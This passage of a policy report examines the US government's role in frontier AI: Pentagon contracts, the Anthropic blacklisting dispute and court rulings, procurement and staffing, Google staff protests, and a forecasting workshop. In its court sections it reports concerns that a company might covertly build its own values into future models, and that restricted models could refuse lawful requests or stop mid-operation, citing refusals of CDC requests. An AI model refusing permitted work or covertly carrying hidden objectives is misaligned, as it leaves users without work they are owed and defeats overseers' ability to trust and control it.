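| Export restrictions on a model | A letter from the Commerce Department | A claim of legal power, unless Congress or a court rejects it |
| Shares in companies | A sale | Any agreements the government made when it bought them |
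| The name "super intelligence" | A new executive order | Websites, forms and job titles to change back |
| The Super Intelligence Force | An announcement | Little, unless Congress gives it a budget |

A new president could also use the same freedom to take more control. If Congress keeps the Defense Production Act's information powers in force, the White House could bring back Biden's reporting requirement by executive order. It could make NSA testing a condition of selling models to the government. It could send another "is informed" letter and keep the restriction in place for longer than the eighteen days the last one lasted.

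An election can therefore change who reports to the government, and perhaps who may use a model, within months. Changing who does the research would take much longer, because companies have the staff and computers, and neither party has passed a law or a budget to move them. If the government built its own data centers and trained its own models before 2029, a new president could order the work to stop, but the government would still own the machines and the weights.

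## Contracts and disputes between the Pentagon and AI companies

An administration states what it wants from AI companies in executive orders, but contracts are better evidence of what it can get, because the companies have to agree to them.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task largely by itself. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the department did not name the missions, though it had talked about using AI for intelligence analysis and logistics.

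The contract's $200 million ceiling is about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Spread evenly over the contract's two years, the ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter. That was less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue even in the third quarter of 2025, when revenue was $1.4 billion, according to its securities filing. The department may have spent much less than the ceiling.

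### Who specified what

The terms stayed mostly secret until September 2026, when The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract records it had obtained by suing the department. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the department stated its goal broadly, asking the companies to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in work ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts call for the department and the company to share information with each other.

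The broad specification suggests that the Pentagon was paying partly for help in working out what frontier models could do for it. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that company engineers are "working in lockstep" with the department. The cooperation looks close, but heavy redactions in the records make it hard to tell who makes the final design decisions. OpenAI's is the only contract for classified networks in the records.

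Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon used a clause in one document to request a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the language and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

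The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft, so it is still unclear which version the two sides signed. If OpenAI is right, it refused a military requirement and still kept its contract, unlike Anthropic. Otherwise, the Pentagon gained some say over how OpenAI tunes a custom model, but not over which frontier model it trains next.

### How companies adapt models for the military

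Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute that followed, describes how these models reach the military:

1. Anthropic trains the model and sets the terms of use. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.
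2. Cloud providers and the department test the model on prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run the tests.
3. Anthropic delivers the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, it cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down.
4. For an update, Anthropic trains a new model, and the testing starts again.

These facts, which neither side disputed, make the company less powerful than it might seem. Anthropic's limits on use were contract terms, and the company could not check whether the military followed them, though it did control what went into the next version of its model.

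In December 2025, the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal for everyday office work, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal first offered Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared to handle sensitive but unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT is similar to the commercial one, with chat, files and custom assistants, and the department expects people to use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

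The Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield platform, has a more direct part in military operations and lets its users call on a frontier model. It is named after Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon effort that Google left after a staff protest in 2018. Palantir built the platform and other companies supply the frontier models, so the Pentagon can replace a model without replacing the whole system, as it had to do in 2026.

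### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, then awarded it the July 2025 contract.

The dispute began that fall over plans to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

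Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a program could be legal and still amount to mass surveillance. He objected to using Claude for autonomous warfare because, he said, it could not yet do this reliably and a mistake could be very grave. He told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models fail, and that he was not second-guessing its conduct of operations. He also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

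The department's main concern was who had authority over military decisions. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for those decisions, and Hegseth did not want a company to have a veto over lawful ones. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that if the department needed an exception to one of the company's limits, it would have to call the company at the time. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but this understandably alarmed the military, since a commander could hardly wait for a company's approval during an attack.

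Thayer (2026), a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute think tank, defends the department along these lines in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he thinks the military faces too much uncertainty when a critical AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He also filed a brief supporting the department in one of the court cases that followed.

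Anthropic could be right about what Claude can safely do, and the department could still be right that the military should decide how to use it. Better test results would not have settled the dispute, because the department wanted to decide for itself how to act on them.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

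The threats contradicted each other, because a designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act would imply that the government needs it. They make more sense as bargaining, since either would hurt the company. Only the Defense Production Act could have given the government the unrestricted model it wanted, but the government never invoked the Act. One likely reason is that it had other suppliers, many of which, Hegseth said at the meeting, had never raised such concerns.

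Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

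Michael gave the formal justification after the announcements, in a four-page memo dated March 2. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that this risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms, sought a role in approving operations and took the dispute to the press. He also said that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. That complaint came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

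Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe that he regarded Anthropic as a likely saboteur while trying to sign a contract with it. He may have seen the designation as a way to get better terms.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

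| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on purchases for the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and the wider bans | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
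| What followed | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had acted without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not fit the law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, but Lin concluded that its evidence for this was mainly the company's public statements.

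The department's argument about future versions was stronger. Anthropic trains each new model out of the military's sight and could quietly build its own moral views into the next one, and testing might not reveal this. The same is true of OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the department needed a reason to worry about Anthropic in particular. A company with strong views about which uses are wrong may have a motive to do this that its rivals lack. But a company that states its objections openly and offers to leave seems less likely to sabotage its models in secret.

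The D.C. Circuit was more willing to leave this judgment to the department. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Rao seemed to see this opacity as a reason to let the department be cautious, whereas Lin had treated it as common to every supplier and so a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

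Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. He pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority found no retaliation, because the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

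On this reasoning, the department doesn't need to show that anyone at Anthropic would act in bad faith. Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In a mild example from the California record, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A unit in combat may not have time to wait for such a fix, though a health agency probably does.

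Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.

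Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary idea of a supply-chain risk. If a supplier openly refuses a use, the military can plan around the refusal or buy elsewhere, but it cannot plan around a hidden flaw. Still, the majority has a point that an openly stated restriction could cause a failure if nobody knows exactly when the model will apply it.

The ruling could affect companies that never go to court. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the unsigned blog Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The department still couldn't force a company to sell it a model. But a company that wants limits on military use now has to consider that the department may call those limits a security risk.

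Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. After September the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply. The California ruling still blocked the ban in the rest of the government and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Lin had stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier, so the courts disagreed more about the penalties that came with the choice than about the choice itself.

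Anthropic filed its petition on October 13. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November and recorded no settlement. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

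### Moving the classified work

The Pentagon began moving its work off Claude before the court cases had ended. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. In early March the department's chief information officer had ordered components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, so the move was running slightly late. It was still quick, given how deeply the military and its contractors had built Claude into their systems.

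Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measured. He also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He may be right, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and so had good reason to present the change as an improvement.

His case for using several suppliers would hold even without the dispute. The Pentagon had relied on a single model for this work, which he called a mistake because the leading model changes so often. If its only supplier had fallen behind, the military would have been stuck with an inferior product. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to drop one that refuses to allow a particular use, which gives the department more bargaining power without having to build anything itself.

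Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The company announced its Mythos model on April 7 and later gave some government partners access to it. According to news reports from around mid-April that Lin cited, NASA and the NSA were starting to deploy the model, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for wider use. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest was removing its older ones. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would use a new model from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

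The disagreement inside the administration continued in early September, when a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm its Anthropic blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

### What the exclusion cost each side

Hegseth's order to contractors threatened to cost Anthropic much more than the loss of its own Pentagon contract. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. Before the court stepped in, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar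 contract had switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic still grew, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. This shows that a leading AI company can do without the Pentagon as a customer, but not that it could survive a boycott by every company that sells to the military. The California court blocked that boycott after four weeks, and the losses could have been far larger without the injunction.

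The exclusion did not stop Anthropic from developing frontier models either. The company announced Mythos less than six weeks after the president's ban, but it had probably done most of the work before the ban, so Mythos is little evidence of the ban's effect on research. The models the Commerce Department restricted in June are somewhat better evidence, because more than three months after the ban, officials thought them powerful enough to keep from foreigners.

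The Pentagon gave up direct use of some of the best available models for most of its work and spent about half a year replacing Claude. It never got Claude on the terms it wanted, but it gained several suppliers and avoided a precedent that a company could limit the military's lawful operations.

When a supplier accepts "any lawful use", the Pentagon comes close to meeting half of the forecasting workshop's test for a government-led project. It can use the finished model as it sees fit within the law, but the company has already decided to build it. The Pentagon bargained hard over how it could use Claude, and may have tried to make an OpenAI model refuse fewer requests, but neither negotiation gave it the power to start or stop the training of a frontier model.

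## Staff, culture and procurement inside the Pentagon and the companies

By September 2026 the Pentagon had several companies' frontier models on its networks. But at a defense conference that month, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude, on a personal subscription, could replace four hours of work on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, has no API, so other software cannot use its models. The official also could not build agents on the portal or use it inside an email inbox.

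Stories like this support a common claim that companies set the pace in AI because of how they work as well as what they own. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, called the divide between Silicon Valley and Washington a greater threat to the country than any foreign adversary, and urged technologists to take government posts with real authority. His speech offered little evidence about how the Pentagon's habits affect research. A simpler explanation for the companies' lead is that they have more computers and pay much better.

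Anonymous testimony can't settle this. The official's estimate implies a twelvefold difference, but readers don't know what the work was, how the official measured the time or whether colleagues would agree. A second anonymous official at the conference was more enthusiastic about government AI and refused to see staff who hadn't run their work through it at least once. In July, the department's trainers were already teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, so the first official may have lacked tools that others had. The complaint about the API is more credible than the ratio because the department could easily disprove it if it were false. Even an accurate ratio would only show how well the government uses finished models, which is a different skill from making them.

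### Where a military project loses time

A Pentagon team that wants to do AI research usually has to buy something first, such as computing time, data or a model. It defines what it needs, studies the market, invites bids and evaluates them. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, that a contract under the standard rules can take two years to award (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). The Pentagon follows the same basic regulation, and officials on an Army program complained that the Pentagon's traditional cycle of five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't suit AI. The report cites a Stanford estimate that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months, which would mean roughly 28-fold growth during a two-year wait.

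Buyers also need experts to write requirements and judge bids, and officials at all five agencies in the review said they had trouble getting such experts. The Pentagon first funded Maven without clear requirements because it wanted results quickly, and officials then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries. Some delay also comes from sensible bargaining. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million annually across the fleet.

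The Pentagon can avoid much of this with "other transaction" agreements, which the standard buying rules don't cover. It used them for the July 2025 deals with four AI companies, so slow procurement did not keep the military from buying frontier AI. GAO warns that these agreements can reduce accountability and transparency.

Before the team can run its software on a military network, an official must formally accept the security risk. Approval for an unclassified network doesn't cover a classified one. ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil more than 13 months after the Pentagon signed contracts with their makers, though negotiations and engineering probably took up some of that time.

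Classified work also requires clearances. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, and its staff would still need individual clearances, which normally go only to US citizens. Frontier companies employ many foreign researchers, who could not join a project on a classified network without an exception. The government has made exceptions for people it especially wanted. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen in 1942, when he led the first controlled nuclear chain reaction for the atomic bomb project.

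Pay makes recruiting harder still. Regular federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, while the most sought-after AI researchers earn tens of millions of dollars. The government could afford a few of them, since even a hundred researchers at $10 million each would cost $1 billion a year, about 2 percent of what the Pentagon requested for sovereign AI infrastructure. The main difficulty is the pay rules, but a contractor that runs a laboratory for the government can pay outside the federal scale.

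Military officers usually change jobs every two or three years. This gives future commanders broad experience, but it's a poor fit for research that depends on what only a few people know. DARPA has done well while also replacing its program managers every few years. But its managers fund research that other people carry out, so the laboratories keep their knowledge when a manager leaves.

### Faster buying with fewer staff

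Hegseth's reforms mostly addressed buying and deployment. In March 2025 he told the department to use a faster process for software by default and to make more use of other transaction agreements. His January 2026 AI strategy called for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that could waive the department's own rules, but not laws such as those on federal pay.

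In February 2025 Hegseth froze civilian hiring at the Pentagon and barred anyone from filling a vacant post without his approval, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The department lost about 10 percent of its civilian workforce that year, according to Lyskawa's *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that needed AI skills, so it is hard to tell how many AI specialists left.

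### Who runs the Super Intelligence Office?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2026, traces several reorganizations of the Pentagon's central AI staff since 2018. In 2022 the Chief Digital and AI Office, which reported to the deputy secretary of defense, replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In August 2025 the department moved the office under its research chief, Emil Michael. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* explains that the original reporting line was meant to raise the priority of the office's work. The move added a level between the office and the department's top leaders, although Michael's strong interest in AI may have made up for this.

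After a presidential order in September 2026, the office became the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. Vincent reports that by late November the leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty. The department had named a new Maven director in August.

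The missing names are documented, but only one source reports the vacancies in that account. An office can withhold its organization chart even when every post is filled. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon technology official, told Vincent that reorganizing was normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail."

The evidence of vacancies is firmer for one part of the office, the division that works on making military AI safe and trustworthy. It had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The division's coordinating council also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from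 four parts of the military said they ran into problems during that gap that the council could have helped with.

Other technology posts changed hands that autumn. The head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, took leave to help set up a command for autonomous warfare, according to Vincent's *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (2026). In November the Pentagon's chief information officer left to become the White House cyber director, as DiMolfetta reports in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (2026).

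This turnover probably slows the Pentagon's adoption of AI, but it has less effect on frontier research, which was never the AI office's main job. Before the renaming, CDAO's *Organization* page described its approach as using advanced private-sector AI and adapting it for defense. Even fully staffed, the office would have depended on companies for frontier models.

### Google's staff protests in 2018 and 2026

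Company staff have sometimes tried to limit their employers' military work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's involvement in "the business of war" through Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

A similar protest failed in 2026. On April 27, more than 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a deal to put its Gemini model on classified military systems. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The employees warned in their letter that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military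 AI Work* (2026).

The signers' main practical objection was that Google could not monitor its AI on a classified network with no outside connection. The objection had merit, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude either. But Google announced the contract within days of the letter.

An anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, told Fortune (2026) that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. That was a quarter of the 2018 total, at a company about twice as large. Opposition may not have fallen that far, because protest had become harder to organize. After the Maven dispute, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, a person told Fortune. Google had also removed its promise about weapons from its AI principles, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse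 classified military work*, so staff could no longer hold management to it.

Some Google employees resigned over the company's military contracts. A director left in June, as Collins reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to stop the deal from inside and wrote limits for government contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner complains that nobody evaluated the limits before Google signed. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electrical grids, resigned in October. She told Biddle in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

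Turner and Liguori gave their names and gave up jobs at a leading laboratory, so their accounts are better evidence of sincere opposition than an anonymous quotation. Their accounts can't show how common that opposition is, because people who resign in protest are unusual almost by definition. Their departures also don't show that Google's research slowed.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

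Older surveys found less hostility to military work than the protests might suggest. Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), published by CSET. Of those surveyed, 38 percent were positive about working with the Pentagon, 39 percent were neutral and 24 percent were negative. Only 7 percent were extremely negative. But the researchers had sent the survey to several thousand people, so the few who replied may not have been typical.

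*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, especially logistics. CSET compared two surveys of technology workers and likewise found that most were willing to do Pentagon work, but that their views depended on its purpose. Anthropic's position in 2026 fits this pattern, since the company accepted most military uses and refused two.

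The surveys date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, the war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, any of which could have changed people's views in either direction. They also covered AI workers in general, while a few hundred people at three or four companies may matter most for frontier research.

### Executives in uniform

While some researchers were leaving over military work, the Army Reserve made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in June 2025, including the technology chiefs of Palantir and Meta and the product chief of OpenAI. Sonu Shankar, who had long worked in the cybersecurity industry, advised the Pentagon before becoming its principal deputy chief information officer in August 2026, according to Harper's *Sonu Shankar appointed as Pentagon principal deputy CIO* (2026).

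People also return to companies from government. The federal government's chief information officer went back to Palantir after thousands of technologists had left government, as Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley report in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (2026). Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former federal AI chiefs and found that government service mostly reinforced the careers they already had. These exchanges may make the Pentagon a better customer and give companies friends inside it, but they do little to build a research staff, because the people who move mostly advise, buy or manage.

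AI companies have also loosened their limits on military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, calls commercial AI companies' growing involvement in defense "patriotic tech." Bego cites an estimate that defense start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. The new enthusiasm for defense may make it harder for the Pentagon to hire, because engineers who want to work on military AI can do so at a start-up, with shares in the company and no federal pay limit.

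### How much the political leadership matters

Hegseth's Pentagon appeals to some technologists and puts off others. Michael came from the technology industry, and in September 2026 Hegseth asked Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, to help lead a study for the department. The January strategy put the military on a "wartime footing". According to GAO, it also gave "Responsible AI" a new emphasis on models without company policies that limit lawful military use. That might appeal to people who think elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI, but probably not to those who signed the Google letter.

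The effect of this administration is difficult to separate from a general dislike of military work. Turner begins his account with killings by immigration officers in January 2026, so his objections went well beyond the Pentagon. Liguori's doubts began with Project Nimbus, a contract with Israel that Google signed in 2021. Google employees held sit-ins against it in 2024, when Biden was president. A new defense secretary might win back some researchers, but others would object to military work under any administration.

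The hiring freeze may have reduced the Pentagon's AI staff more than anything Hegseth said, because it kept out people who wanted to work there.

### Culture against money and computers

Universities are a useful test of the claim that culture holds the military back. They have no rotating officers, they welcome foreign researchers, and most of their work needs no clearance. They still fell behind companies as frontier models became more expensive to train. If the military had a university's culture but kept its current computers, it would probably fall behind too.

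Meta's failure to catch up with the leaders by early 2026 suggests that money and computers aren't enough either. Meta already worked like a technology company, so it seems to have lacked something harder to buy, perhaps a team of the right people who had worked together for long enough. Frequent turnover and slow clearances would make such a team especially hard for the Pentagon to build.

The Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work within months once its leaders insisted, which suggests that its culture is less fixed than people assume. But that job had a clear end, and research requires the same people to keep making good decisions for years.

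Money therefore seems to be the first obstacle to a military lead, and culture would remain an obstacle even if Congress provided the money. The Pentagon could avoid many of its own rules by hiring a company to run the project, as the Army did with DuPont. The project would then have the company's pay scale and habits, but the company would probably want to run the research its own way, as DuPont did.

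## Forecasts of a government-led or military-led project

At a 2025 workshop, eleven people assigned probabilities to five arrangements, one of which is a company running a project for the government in its own way, as DuPont did. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, organized the workshop and published the results in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. This is probably the most careful numerical forecast of whether the US government will lead frontier AI, but it predates the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and the evidence of late 2026 that AI research is speeding up.

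### Eleven people, three hours

The organizers called their milestone AIR-10, an AI system that speeds up research on algorithms tenfold. Faster progress from larger training runs or better chips doesn't count. In principle, someone could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and other teams one week with the new system. Judges would compare the results without knowing which team produced each one.

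Participants had to assume that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimate the chance that it comes from a government-led project, in which the government acquires the model and controls when training starts and stops. Their estimates therefore don't measure whether AIR-10 will arrive, and they cover almost seven years after President Trump's term ends.

The organizers drew up a list of 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 came: six forecasters and five policy experts, who had experience at the Pentagon, the CIA, IARPA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. The online session lasted three hours:

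1. A professional forecaster trained the group in putting numbers on uncertain events.
2. Participants made private forecasts and wrote down their reasons.
3. The organizers revealed everyone's forecasts under pseudonyms, then presented their data on 35 past technologies.
4. A facilitator from RAND, a research organization, led a discussion of the disagreements.
5. Participants made their final forecasts, which the organizers averaged.

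This procedure is a variant of the Delphi method, an older way of pooling expert opinion. The organizers preferred this variant because it doesn't require a consensus, which would have made the group look more certain than it was.

### One in three for the government, one in six for the military

The final estimates averaged 34 percent overall, 28 percent among the forecasters and 40 percent among the policy experts. Participants also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the estimate of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information. On average, that range ran from 11 to 61 percent.

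| Form of government-led project | Chance | What participants thought would help or hinder it |
|---|---:|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government could avoid picking a winner, but rival companies might not work well together |
| One willing contractor | 9% | Companies want to build AIR-10 anyway, but Congress would have to pay |
| One government laboratory | 4% | Government laboratories are far behind in computers and especially in talent |
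| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A disaster could prompt it, but officials might not recognize the crucial training run in time |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A rival country's breakthrough could prompt it, but public opinion and lobbyists would oppose it |

The 4 percent for nationalization covers only a government takeover of an AI company during the final project, not the chance of a takeover at any time. If the government took over a company before the project began, the project would count as the work of a government laboratory, and a takeover after the model was finished would not make the project government-led. Two participants thought a takeover was more likely after the model was finished, because officials would have seen what it could do.

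The organizers also asked who would control a government-led project if one built AIR-10. Participants gave the Pentagon or an intelligence agency a 46 percent chance (experts 53 percent, forecasters 40 percent). Four argued that national security would be the main reason for the project, so a security agency would probably run it. Arguing against this, one participant pointed out that the Energy Department has more high-performance computers, and another said that military control might exclude the foreign researchers that leading companies depend on.

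Multiplying the two averages gives about a one in six chance of a military-led project (0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16). This is approximate, because a product of averages can differ from the average of each person's own product. If the people who expected government leadership also tended to expect military control, the true average would be higher. The experts did give higher answers than the forecasters to both questions, but multiplying each group's averages separately gives 21 percent for the experts and 11 percent for the forecasters, which is still about 16 percent when weighted by group size. The figure also includes civilian intelligence agencies such as the CIA, so "military" is a slightly too narrow label for it.

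### What a small workshop can't settle

The organizers report that participants' estimates changed fairly little on average after discussion. First answers also closely predicted final ones, with an R² of 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit), though a high R² alone would not rule out a large shift if everyone had moved by the same amount. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the historical data.

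Participants did not become more certain either. The average width of their ranges went from 49 percentage points to 50. The two people with the lowest final estimates started with narrow ranges, 2–16 percent and 0–25 percent, and ended with much wider ones.

The gap between experts and forecasters may mean little, because the group was so small that raising one expert's answer by 60 points would produce the whole gap. The experts knew more about how the government works, but may have overestimated the reach of institutions where they had worked. Skilled forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions about the next year or so, which is some reason to prefer the forecasters' 28 percent. Evidence about forecasts a decade ahead is much scarcer, and the main study of them covered slow-moving trends, whereas a government takeover of AI research would be an abrupt change.

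The organizers got broadly similar results with three other statistical methods, so the 34 percent doesn't depend much on how they averaged the answers. Their choice of participants and milestone matters more. Several participants thought officials might overlook AIR-10 and react only to a later, more alarming system. A government could therefore miss the first AIR-10, take charge a year later and still lead frontier research.

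### Public forecasts are lower, and thinner

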